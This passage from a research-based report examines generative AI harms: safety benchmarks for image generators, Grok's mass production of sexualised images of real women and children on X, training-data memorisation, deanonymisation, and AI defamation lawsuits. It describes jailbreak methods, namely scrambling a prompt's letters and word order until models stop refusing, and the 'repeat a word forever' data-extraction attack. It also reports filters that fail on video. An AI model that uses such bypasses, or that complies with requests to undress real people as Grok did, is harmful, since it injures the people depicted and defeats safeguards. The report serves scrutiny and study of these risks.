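To isolate the cause, researchers would have to train two copies of one language model on equal amounts of new data, teach only one copy to make pictures, and then give both the same safety training. Peng and colleagues' results support their more modest conclusion that current methods do not reliably preserve the original safety training. A product that uses a merged model can still be fairly safe. Gemini 2.5 handled all seven tasks and responded safely 87% of the time, compared with 68% for Tar-7B and 53% for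 Bagel, although its filters may account for much of that lead.

### Results for newer models

Developers have since replaced the commercial models in these tests. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, version 2.5 in September and version 2.6 in November. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of the April version with prompts written to make it break OpenAI's rules. Of the 3,112 resulting images, 685 (22%) broke the rules. The check on the prompt caught 77% of these, and the check on the image caught 87%. Together they missed 27, or 0.9% of all the images.

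Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons about a request before drawing and turns many harmful requests into harmless ones. Only 6.7% of the images from this mode broke the rules, but the prompt check flagged the requests behind just 48% of those images.

OpenAI reports that unsafe pictures got past the filters in Images 2.5 for 1.09% of hostile prompts with one model and 1.41% with another. The rate for Images 2.0 on the same test was 1.64%, a difference small enough to be chance. In April, OpenAI had found a rate of 0.9% for Images 2.0, so these rates depend heavily on the test.

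These tests show what could happen when somebody tries to get an unsafe image, but not how often anybody tries. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Applying the 1.09% to that number would give 44 million unsafe images a week, which is far too high because hardly any users are trying to break the rules. UniSAFE's results don't carry over to ordinary use either, because its harmful requests were deliberately made to look innocent. The tests also use fixed prompts, while a determined user can keep rewording a request until something works.

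Outside researchers got a much worse result with requests for images that are dangerous because of what people can do with them, even if they show nothing shocking. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiled 669 such requests, including ones for diagrams, fake records and imitation app screens. Eleven image generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.4%, while Google's Nano Banana Pro refused 2.5% and xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0 about 1%.

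Three AI judges scored each image from 1 to 5 on how fully it served the harmful purpose, and their scores closely matched human ratings on a sample of 300 images. The share of images scoring above 4 was 95% for GPT Image 2, 86% for Google's Nano Banana Pro, and 25% for the less capable original Nano Banana. Ordinary progress in image quality also helps forgers, because accurate small print and neat layouts make a fake record more convincing. Five existing safety detectors recognised only between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful images.

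These results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. OpenAI counted violations of its own policy in categories such as violence and sexual content, whereas Zhu and colleagues chose requests by their harmful purpose. The closest category in OpenAI's September test is probably violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. It had the worst results of any category, but only about 3% of its prompts led to an unsafe picture. Different prompts and definitions of harm probably explain much of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that a low failure rate in a developer's own test may not extend to harms the test wasn't designed to cover.

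A provider that guarded only chat text would leave the same dangerous knowledge available through images. In its own testing, OpenAI prompted Images 2.0 for infographics that could help a novice make dangerous substances such as toxins, and asked a bioweapons expert to review them. In a few cases the expert found them accurate enough to help. OpenAI responded by applying a version of its biological safety policy to every image that goes into or comes out of the product.

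### Video and voice

UniSAFE and Uni-SafeBench cover only text and still images, so the argument that video and voice carry extra risk is based on how these media work, without comparable measurements.

Images 2.6 can already turn a still picture into a short animated loop. In longer video, harm can also come from the order of events. A shot of a man handing over an envelope and a shot of an official counting money are each unremarkable, but one after the other they suggest a bribe. A filter that examined frames one at a time would have no reason to block either shot. Video also takes more work to check, because ten seconds at 24 frames a second contain 240 pictures. A provider that saves money by checking only some of them may miss something that appears briefly.

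Voice cloning uses a recording of the speaker instead of an uploaded photograph. The words can be ordinary, such as a request to pay a bill, but they are dangerous because the listener believes they come from a daughter or an employer. A filter that checks the transcript won't flag them, so the provider has to establish whose voice it is and whether that person agreed to the copy. The listener also has few clues that the voice is fake, since a phone call has no visible hands or background to check for mistakes, and a poor connection can hide flaws in the voice.

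Live conversation also leaves less time for checks. OpenAI can hold back a finished picture until its monitor has examined it, and the user only waits a little longer. A system that talks with someone in real time has to start speaking before it is clear where the conversation is going, so a filter may not detect a fraud until the victim has already fallen for it.

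## How did Grok come to produce sexualised images of real people?

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which at the end of 2025 also owned the social network X. Grok has a public account on X, and when someone tags it in a reply, it answers in the same thread, where other users can see it. In late December 2025, xAI added a feature that let X users edit pictures with Grok. A user could now reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok and describe a change in a few words, and Grok would post the altered photograph in the thread.

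### The surge and the first limits

Grok could make sexual images before the editing feature arrived. In August 2025, xAI introduced a "spicy" mode on Grok's website that allowed adult content, including full nudity, according to the timeline in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. On X, users asked Grok's public account to put women in bikinis, and these requests grew through December. The editing feature arrived on December 29, according to The Independent.

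Two days later, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for The New York Times that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before. The feature and Musk's post came so close together that these totals can't show how much each contributed to the rise.

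In the first days, the closest thing to an official response came from Grok. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Grok's account said "we" had found "lapses in safeguards" and were urgently fixing them. Grok also posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16. But Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out that Grok wrote the apology because a user asked for one, and that xAI had made no statement. The apology is therefore not evidence of what xAI knew or planned. On January 3, Musk warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.

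X limited the Grok account's image generation to paying users on January 8 or 9 (reports differ). According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before this change and virtually all of them afterwards. Paying users could still make the same kinds of images. On January 14, X announced a technical block on editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

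### What tests found after the block

In late December, about half of the images in AI Forensics' sample showed people in minimal attire. On January 13 and 14, fewer than 10% did, so some of the new safeguards were probably working before X announced them. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, as would happen if the safeguards blocked only particular garments.

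The new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, including deepfakes (realistic fake images) of politicians. It reported images of suspected minors to the French authorities. AI Forensics doesn't explain in its brief how it chose the conversations, so they are a poor guide to typical use, but they show that Grok could still produce such material.

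For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested whether Grok would produce sexualised images of people after being warned that those people did not consent. It did so for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) later that month, according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. With so few prompts, the drop could be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined the same or nearly identical prompts, so refusing was technically possible at the time.

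In June, the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). So the company was still hosting such images five months after its promises, although some may have been old.

### Did xAI build Grok for this?

The company, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames users who broke its rules. In November 2026, it responded to lawsuits from Virginia and Oregon by saying that people who tried to generate sexual content involving minors were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Harrison Dupré, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, 2026). It also said that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections. The company has brought at least three federal lawsuits against users, according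 to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

AI Forensics argues that users did not need to circumvent anything, because simple requests worked. The two accounts partly concern different products, since the company was defending Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, while AI Forensics was describing the public account on X, where most of the sexualised images showed people in underwear or swimwear. But *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the data report behind the AI Forensics brief, also documents Grok complying with plain requests for sexual changes to a photograph that a teenager had posted of herself. The company's explanation therefore does not account for much of what happened on X in those weeks.

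Former employees describe a deliberate move towards sexual content. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that in spring 2025, xAI asked the staff who shaped Grok's answers to sign a waiver accepting work with sexual and disturbing material. According to The Independent's summary of the investigation, xAI allegedly weakened its safeguards against sexual material, trained the chatbot to hold lewd conversations, and ignored warnings from staff. ForkLog adds that Musk introduced a performance measure based on the seconds users spent active. It also reports that xAI had only two or three people working to prevent serious harm, and that X's safety team repeatedly warned that the tools could make sexual images of children or celebrities.

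The investigation drew on documents and about half a dozen former employees, according to Heise's *Media report*. Former employees may have grievances, and the waiver alone proves little, because staff who train a filter to block sexual images also have to look at them. The claims about weakened safeguards and ignored warnings are more serious. Devin Kim, a former engineer, made a similar complaint in court. He alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

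Virginia's lawsuit points to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each request. According to the complaint, xAI's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Assuming good intent is reasonable when a user asks a medical question, but when a user asks to alter someone else's photograph, the person in the photograph bears the risk if the user's intent is bad.

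These allegations concern permissive design and weak safeguards, not training Grok to undress real people. Grok didn't need such training, because a generator that can draw nude adults and edit a photograph while keeping the face can combine the two abilities, as with the forged identity card. Perhaps nobody trained Grok for this, but the misuse was reasonably foreseeable because xAI had deliberately offered nudity as a feature and staff had reportedly warned the company about the combination.

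Allowing sexual content also makes safeguards harder to design. A provider that allows some nudity has to decide, often from a single photograph, whether the person shown is real, has consented and is an adult. Blocking all nudity avoids those decisions. In Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn warned that a developer without a hard line would face "more gray areas".

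State attorneys general wrote to xAI in January that the ability to create non-consensual intimate images "appears to be a feature, not a bug", according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, notes that the attorneys general did not accuse the company of designing Grok for malicious purposes. These positions are compatible, because a company can want a permissive product to attract users without wanting anyone to be abused. Virginia's later complaint goes further and alleges that the weak safeguards were intentional, a claim the courts have yet to decide.

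### Why the counts differ

Four groups measured how much of Grok's public output was sexual. Bouchaud used one of Google's Gemini models to classify 20,000 images from the last week of December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. Later, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), from Delft University of Technology, examined whole conversations, including users' requests.

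| Count | Images posted | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% of 20,000 images, or about 3.0 million in total |
| New York Times | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in total |
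| Delft | February 19 to March 27 | Conversations in which a user asked for an intimate image of a real person and got it | 2.94% to 3.05% of 50,041 conversations |

The first three results are closer than they look, because the New York Times estimate covers only women. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with minimal attire showed women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of all the images, close to the Times's 41%. If 81% of CCDH's sexualised images also showed women, its figure for women alone would be 53%, which would account for half of the 24-point difference between CCDH and the Times. The rest probably comes from differences in definitions and classifiers, since the Times chose a conservative estimate.

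Another count is consistent with these. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January. That is about 160,000 a day, compared with averages of 200,000 in the Times estimate and 273,000 in CCDH's. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives 6,700 as Oh's total for the whole day, but the hourly figure fits the other counts much better.

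None of the January counts measures how many images lacked consent. CCDH counted any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses and fluids, so the bikini picture that Musk shared of himself would have qualified. CCDH also did not consider the prompts, so it could not separate edits of real photographs from images Grok generated from text alone, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains. Its result therefore supports a figure of three million sexualised images, but not three million victims or three million non-consensual images.

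Bouchaud provides indirect evidence about consent. About 95% of the posts that tagged Grok were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. This suggests that people were mostly editing other people's pictures. However, these figures cover all requests to Grok, including questions, and as few as a quarter of the posts may have requested images.

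The Delft researchers could see users' requests as well as the images. They counted a conversation only if the user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok supplied it. In 57 of the 1,526 such conversations, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and leaving these out lowers the rate from 3.05% to 2.94%. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge that a request's wording is only a rough guide to consent. A man who asks for an intimate image of his girlfriend might have her permission, and a user who writes "put me in lingerie" might have uploaded someone else's photograph.

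The Delft rate is about a twentieth of CCDH's, but the difference can't be used to measure how much X's safeguards reduced the abuse. The Delft sample begins five weeks after the January 14 block, uses a much narrower definition, and counts conversations instead of images. It also has no comparable data from before the block.

The Delft rate may also be somewhat too low. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a single researcher checked them by hand and confirmed 58%. Nobody checked all of the roughly 47,000 unflagged conversations. The model missed very few cases in a validation sample, but that sample contained only 100 unflagged conversations. If the model missed one case in every 100 unflagged conversations, it would have missed about 470, which would raise the rate to about 4%. The researchers also had to leave out 1,436 conversations because the images were no longer available,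 perhaps because X had removed them. Even if all of those were abusive, the rate would be below 6%.

### Images of children

CCDH judged that 101 of the 20,000 images it sampled were sexualised images of people who were likely children. The sample was one in every 231 images, so the estimated total is about 23,300. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces this calculation.

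A different random sample would have contained a slightly different number. For a rare event, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, here about 10. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from 81 to 121 images in the sample, or about 19,000 to 28,000 in total after multiplying by 231. For sexualised images of all ages, the same kind of calculation gives a range of only 2.97 to 3.03 million, because the sample contained almost 13,000 such images.

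These ranges account only for sampling error. A larger uncertainty is whether the people pictured were children, because neither people nor AI models can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old by looking. Bouchaud estimated that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but this included people in ordinary clothes and 18-year-olds, who are adults. When he examined those images by hand, he found 30 young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is 0.15% of his sample, compared with CCDH's rate of 0.5%. He covered an earlier week and used a narrower definition, so the two results need not conflict. At his rate, 4.6 million images would still include about 7,000 of this kind.

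At least some of the children were real. Engadget describes a selfie that a girl took before school, which Grok edited to show her in a bikini. Three teenagers in Tennessee are suing over sexual images, and Harrison Dupré reports that abusers made the images of one plaintiff from yearbook and homecoming photographs. The Internet Watch Foundation also linked Grok to imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator.

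X removed some of the images, but on January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on the site. Engadget reported that pictures from removed posts remained available to anyone with their direct URL.

### What users asked for

Fontana and colleagues had a language model sort the 1,526 conversations by type of request, and three-quarters fell into at least two types. Users asked for more revealing clothing in 60% of the conversations and for a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit, in 54%. In 42%, they asked Grok to remove clothing or show more of the body. Less common requests were for a different pose (20%), see-through or otherwise altered material (15%), and larger body parts (10%).

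Many of these requests, like those in the UniSAFE tests, look harmless without the picture. For example, some users supplied one photograph of a person and another of a costume.

Only 5% of the conversations included a specific request for swimwear, although bikinis had been the typical request in the weeks before the January block. The study includes only requests that Grok fulfilled, so the block may have prevented bikini images but not images of other outfits. That would match what Conger and colleagues found in January, but without an earlier sample for comparison, this explanation is only plausible.

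Most conversations (86%) targeted one person, and 81% of the targets appeared to be women. Private individuals made up 23% of the targets, content creators 25% and celebrities 24%. These three figures are unreliable because the model used to classify targets identified their public role correctly only 52% of the time in a check. It often confused private individuals with content creators, and a woman with 3,000 followers could be either. The study gives better evidence that the abuse went well beyond a few celebrities, since no named person appeared in more than 28 of the 1,526 conversations.

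The requests came from 839 people, about 4% of the users in the sample who had Grok make an image. Most made only one abusive request, but the 170 who made more accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active for 20%. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* also found that prolific users were responsible for a substantial share of the abuse on January 7. Suspending the most active accounts would therefore help, but even if X had stopped every repeat user after a first offence, more than half of the cases would have remained, made up of 669 from one-time users and the first request from each of the 170 repeat users.

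### Making and publishing in one step

Before Grok, someone who wanted to publish a fake nude of a colleague had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, make the picture in private and post it somewhere. Fontana and colleagues argue that Grok's place inside X combined these steps into one. The tool and the photograph were already on the site, and the reply containing the finished picture was a public post.

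Merging the steps makes abuse easier for someone acting on impulse, who no longer has to look for a specialised site or decide separately whether to publish the result. It also changes who sees the picture, because a reply under the victim's own post is visible to her followers, whereas a fake on an obscure forum may never reach her or her friends. Conger and colleagues report that one woman who found a sexualised image of herself on X wrote, "I didn't give you my permission".

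The size of the surge fits this argument but doesn't prove it. The Centre for Information Resilience notes that people abused ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana far less visibly. But those tools had stronger safeguards and were not built into a social network in the same way, so it's unclear from the comparison which difference mattered more. Abuse in a private chat is also harder to see. The argument doesn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could make more explicit images without posting them.

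### Nudify services and harm to victims

Tools made specifically to undress people in photographs, known as nudify services, existed well before Grok's editing feature. Fontana and colleagues review a 2025 study by Gibson and colleagues of 20 popular nudify websites. Many of these sites targeted women and offered to place people in sexual positions as well as undress them. Williams studied 29 undressing apps the same year and found that their features, marketing and ways of making money encouraged abuse.

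Grok's marginal risk therefore comes mostly from ease and scale. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to researchers cited by Conger and colleagues. Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. A deepfake video is usually more explicit and takes more work than a picture of someone in a bikini, but this difference in what was counted probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

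Grok also seems to have stayed in app stores because it is general-purpose. Apple and Google prohibit apps that produce such images and had removed similar nudify apps, but Engadget reported in January that both still offered Grok. Removing Grok, unlike removing a nudify app, would also take away a chatbot that many people use for harmless questions.

The best evidence on harm to victims comes from research on sexual images shared without consent, most of which predates Grok's editing feature. In a 2021 study cited by Fontana and colleagues, McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 people and described isolation, broken relationships and a lasting sense of threat. Interviews can't show how common these effects are, and the research does not separate fakes from real photographs. But some of the harm plausibly depends on what other people see and believe, so a convincing fake could cause it too.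 No study has yet followed the people whose pictures Grok altered.

Victims also have trouble getting images removed. Qiwei and colleagues tested X's reporting system in 2024 by posting AI-made nude images and reporting them. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported as copyright violations. Reports to the authorities can fail as well. According to Harrison Dupré, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of child abuse material in the United States, found more than 90% of xAI's reports unusable because they lacked key information.

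## How do these models affect privacy, reputation and equal treatment?

The people who used Grok to undress strangers in images did so deliberately, but a model can also harm someone when a user asks an ordinary question, such as who a neighbour is or what salary to request. The person harmed may never have used the product.

### Memorised training data

A model has memorised a training example when it can reproduce the example nearly word for word or pixel for pixel. This results from pretraining, because a network can best predict a passage that appears hundreds of times in the data by learning the passage itself. Models memorise only part of their training data, usually a small part.

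In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate large amounts of text. They selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, including details that appeared in only one document. ChatGPT still revealed training data after post-training. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told it to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began producing other text, and they recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200.

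Models can also reproduce whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book, cut short, and told it to continue exactly as in the original. If the answer was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more. They then measured how much of the book the model had reproduced, counting only long, nearly exact stretches to exclude short phrases that matched by chance.

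Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain instruction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team changed letters, capitals and word order in the instruction until one version worked. Even if each version had only an independent one-in-1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, at least one of 5,000 versions would succeed more than 99% of the time. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

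| Model | Altered versions of the instruction needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Each figure comes from one run with settings chosen for that model, so the table is not a ranking. Harry Potter is also an extreme case. The team tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. Developers have since replaced these models, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems when the team rechecked in December 2025.

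The book results overstate the risk to most people's personal details, because a famous novel has many copies and quotations online, while a private person's address may appear once or twice. The risk is higher for someone whose details many sites have copied, for example from a leaked customer list.

Image generators also memorise training pictures. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each caption. When many of the 500 were almost identical, the model was probably reproducing a training picture instead of generating a new one. They found about 100 near-copies, some of them photographs of real people. That is roughly one for every 3,500 captions, in a sample drawn from the pictures most likely to be memorised.

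*Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews research finding that how much a model memorises depends on its capacity, the size of its training dataset and the duplication in that dataset. It also distinguishes copies of a whole image from copies of one part, which are harder to detect. If a model reproduced someone's face against a new background, for instance, a comparison of whole images might miss it.

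Removing duplicates before training helps, but a firm that builds on somebody else's model can't do that. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) offers such firms a method that steers the generator away from the memorised picture during generation. Steering too hard can make the image incoherent or unrelated to the prompt.

### Copyright

US developers argue that training on protected works is fair use, an exception to copyright that favours uses that add a new purpose or meaning. That argument is weaker when the model reproduces the work itself. In June 2025, the judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* found that training on books can be fair use, with limitations. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the plaintiffs in both cases had not brought compelling evidence that the models could output substantial copies of their books. The Harry Potter results are evidence of that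 kind, although a court may treat copies produced by one plain request differently from copies that took 5,179 scrambled requests.

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle the *Bartz* case. The settlement concerned pirated copies the company had downloaded and did not resolve the legal consequences when a model reproduces a book.

European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, after ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court found that both the output and the memorised text inside the model can infringe copyright. The case went to appeal. The same month, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its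 weights did not store the pictures.

Programmers sued GitHub and OpenAI under a US law that protects the copyright information attached to a work. An appeals court rejected their claim because the companies' coding tools generate new works and do not alter existing copies, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

### Finding out where and who someone is

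A model can also expose a fact it never memorised by inferring it from clues. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for details such as the writer's location, income and sex. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. One clue was a writer's complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre Melbourne is known for. The reference answers came from people who had read the same profiles, so the score measures agreement with careful human readers, who could be wrong about the writer.

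Photographs contain similar clues, such as road markings, plants and the style of a front garden. Luo, Lu and colleagues collected 50 photographs of people in settings that might reveal their location for *Doxing via the Lens* (2025). OpenAI's o3 placed 60% of them within a mile of the true location. With only 50 photographs, the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 74%, but even 46% is high for a task that used to need local knowledge or hours of searching. Covering the most revealing features made the model less accurate.

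Models can also link a pseudonymous account to a name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used language models to extract identifying details from people's writing, search for possible matches and compare the best candidates. In their most successful test, the method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that precision.

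The researchers could check the answers only for accounts whose owners they could already identify. In one test they took Hacker News profiles that users had linked to LinkedIn and removed the links. These users may be less careful about anonymity than a whistleblower, who would probably be harder to identify.

Refusal is a poor defence against models inferring where a photo was taken. A provider can train a model not to name people from their faces, but users also have harmless reasons to ask about a photo's location, such as sorting old holiday pictures. The model can't distinguish a photo the user took from one copied from an ex-partner's profile.

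People whose data went into a model have few ways to get it removed. Civil society experts consulted by the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights noted in *Governing Generative AI* (2026) that people may object to the use of their data, but developers cannot easily remove it after training. Many people also don't know they have a reason to object. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 960 US adults, found that respondents were widely aware that chatbots invent things but much less aware of problems in how developers collect data.

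### The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that two boys aged 7 and 10 had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that Holmen, their father, had been convicted of murdering them and of trying to murder his third son. It added that he was serving the maximum sentence of 21 years.

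ChatGPT labelled a Norwegian man named Holmen a child murderer. The crime never happened, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and does have three sons, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to a real one. noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, set out these facts in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority on March 20, 2025. It had also searched newspaper archives for a real crime behind the story and found none, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*.

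Nobody has established why ChatGPT produced this story, but next-token prediction makes such stories possible. When a user asks about an unfamiliar name, a language model still produces likely words, and post-training has trained it to answer with a short biography. ChatGPT's answer began by calling Holmen an individual who "gained attention due to a tragic event". Most people without a public role who gain attention do so through a crime or an accident, so a crime is a likely continuation. Each new sentence then has to fit the previous ones, and an account of a double murder in Norway is likely to go on to mention a long prison sentence and a shocked community. The true details are harder to explain. Trondheim is a fair guess for someone with a Norwegian name, but the model was less likely to guess that Holmen has three sons.

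A person's real connection to a crime can also lead a model to make false claims about them. ChatGPT described a German court reporter as a criminal after mixing him up with the cases he had covered, according to heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

noyb's legal argument is that OpenAI broke Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which also applies in Norway. The article requires personal data to be accurate and obliges companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. OpenAI warns users that its answers may be wrong about real people, which noyb treats as an admission that the product cannot comply.

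Complying would be difficult because a model has no entry under "Holmen" to correct. When noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could block certain prompts but not correct the information, heise reports. Blocking hides the error without removing whatever in the weights produced it. noyb therefore wants the regulator to make OpenAI fine-tune the model as well as delete the answer. It also suggests a fine. ChatGPT now searches the web and no longer tells the story about Holmen.

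noyb had asked Norway to keep the case, arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office had no real say over the model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had nevertheless become the lead authority by the end of June 2025. In November 2026, noyb still listed the case as pending, with no entry in its log since that change.

Holmen found the story only because he asked about himself. Most people never do, and an employer or landlord who asks about them has little reason to tell them the answer.

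### Defamation suits in the United States and Germany

In *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh counted nine US suits over allegedly defamatory AI output by June 2026. The person suing must generally show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact to someone else and was at fault. A public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

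OpenAI won the first major defamation ruling over chatbot output in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly named the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of fraud and embezzlement. A Georgia court found that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken this as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the document. Dori (2025), in *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, explains that Walters also failed to show fault because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

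Two later plaintiffs have tried to prove fault by showing that Google knew about the problem. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck first complained to Google in December 2023 and is suing over 22 statements from August to October 2025, including false accusations of rape and a fictitious criminal record. On July 24, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed that it can for the purpose of its motion. At this stage, Delaware requires only that a plaintiff could conceivably win.

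Some of Starbuck's evidence is the chatbot's own output, which stated that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. The user count could be false, like the chatbot's claim about an ex-wife, and Google's own logs would be much better evidence. Adams declined to reject the bias theory before the two sides had exchanged evidence. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a similar falsehood and later dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

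James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is suing Google in Illinois over AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. He alleges that in May 2025 they described him as serving a life sentence for killing three women. Google argued that a disclaimer meant the summaries were not statements of fact. In September 2026, a federal judge let part of the case proceed, partly because the two sides disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, and Bot Mutiny had found no response from Google as of the next day.

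Keene alleges in his new complaint that Google apologised after he objected to the murder story, but that later summaries called him a gun dealer and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Google can block a sentence it knows about, but the model can still produce a different falsehood, so a warning may achieve little. Courts in ordinary defamation cases have rarely had to decide whether knowledge of one error amounts to reckless disregard of the next, because a newspaper can stop printing a story.

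Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may have a stronger case. It says Google's AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, and it can point to a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. It also doesn't appear to be a public figure, so it would not need to prove actual malice. In January 2026, a federal judge returned the case to state court because Google had missed a deadline (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, 2026).

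Linking to real sources does not prevent all such errors. Sergii Grybniak is suing Google and X over summaries that said a federal court had held him responsible for fraud. US regulators had accused him of fraud, but the court ruled against him only for selling unregistered securities, and he settled without admitting the rest. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that his complaint resembles an ordinary libel suit against a newspaper that overstated an accusation.

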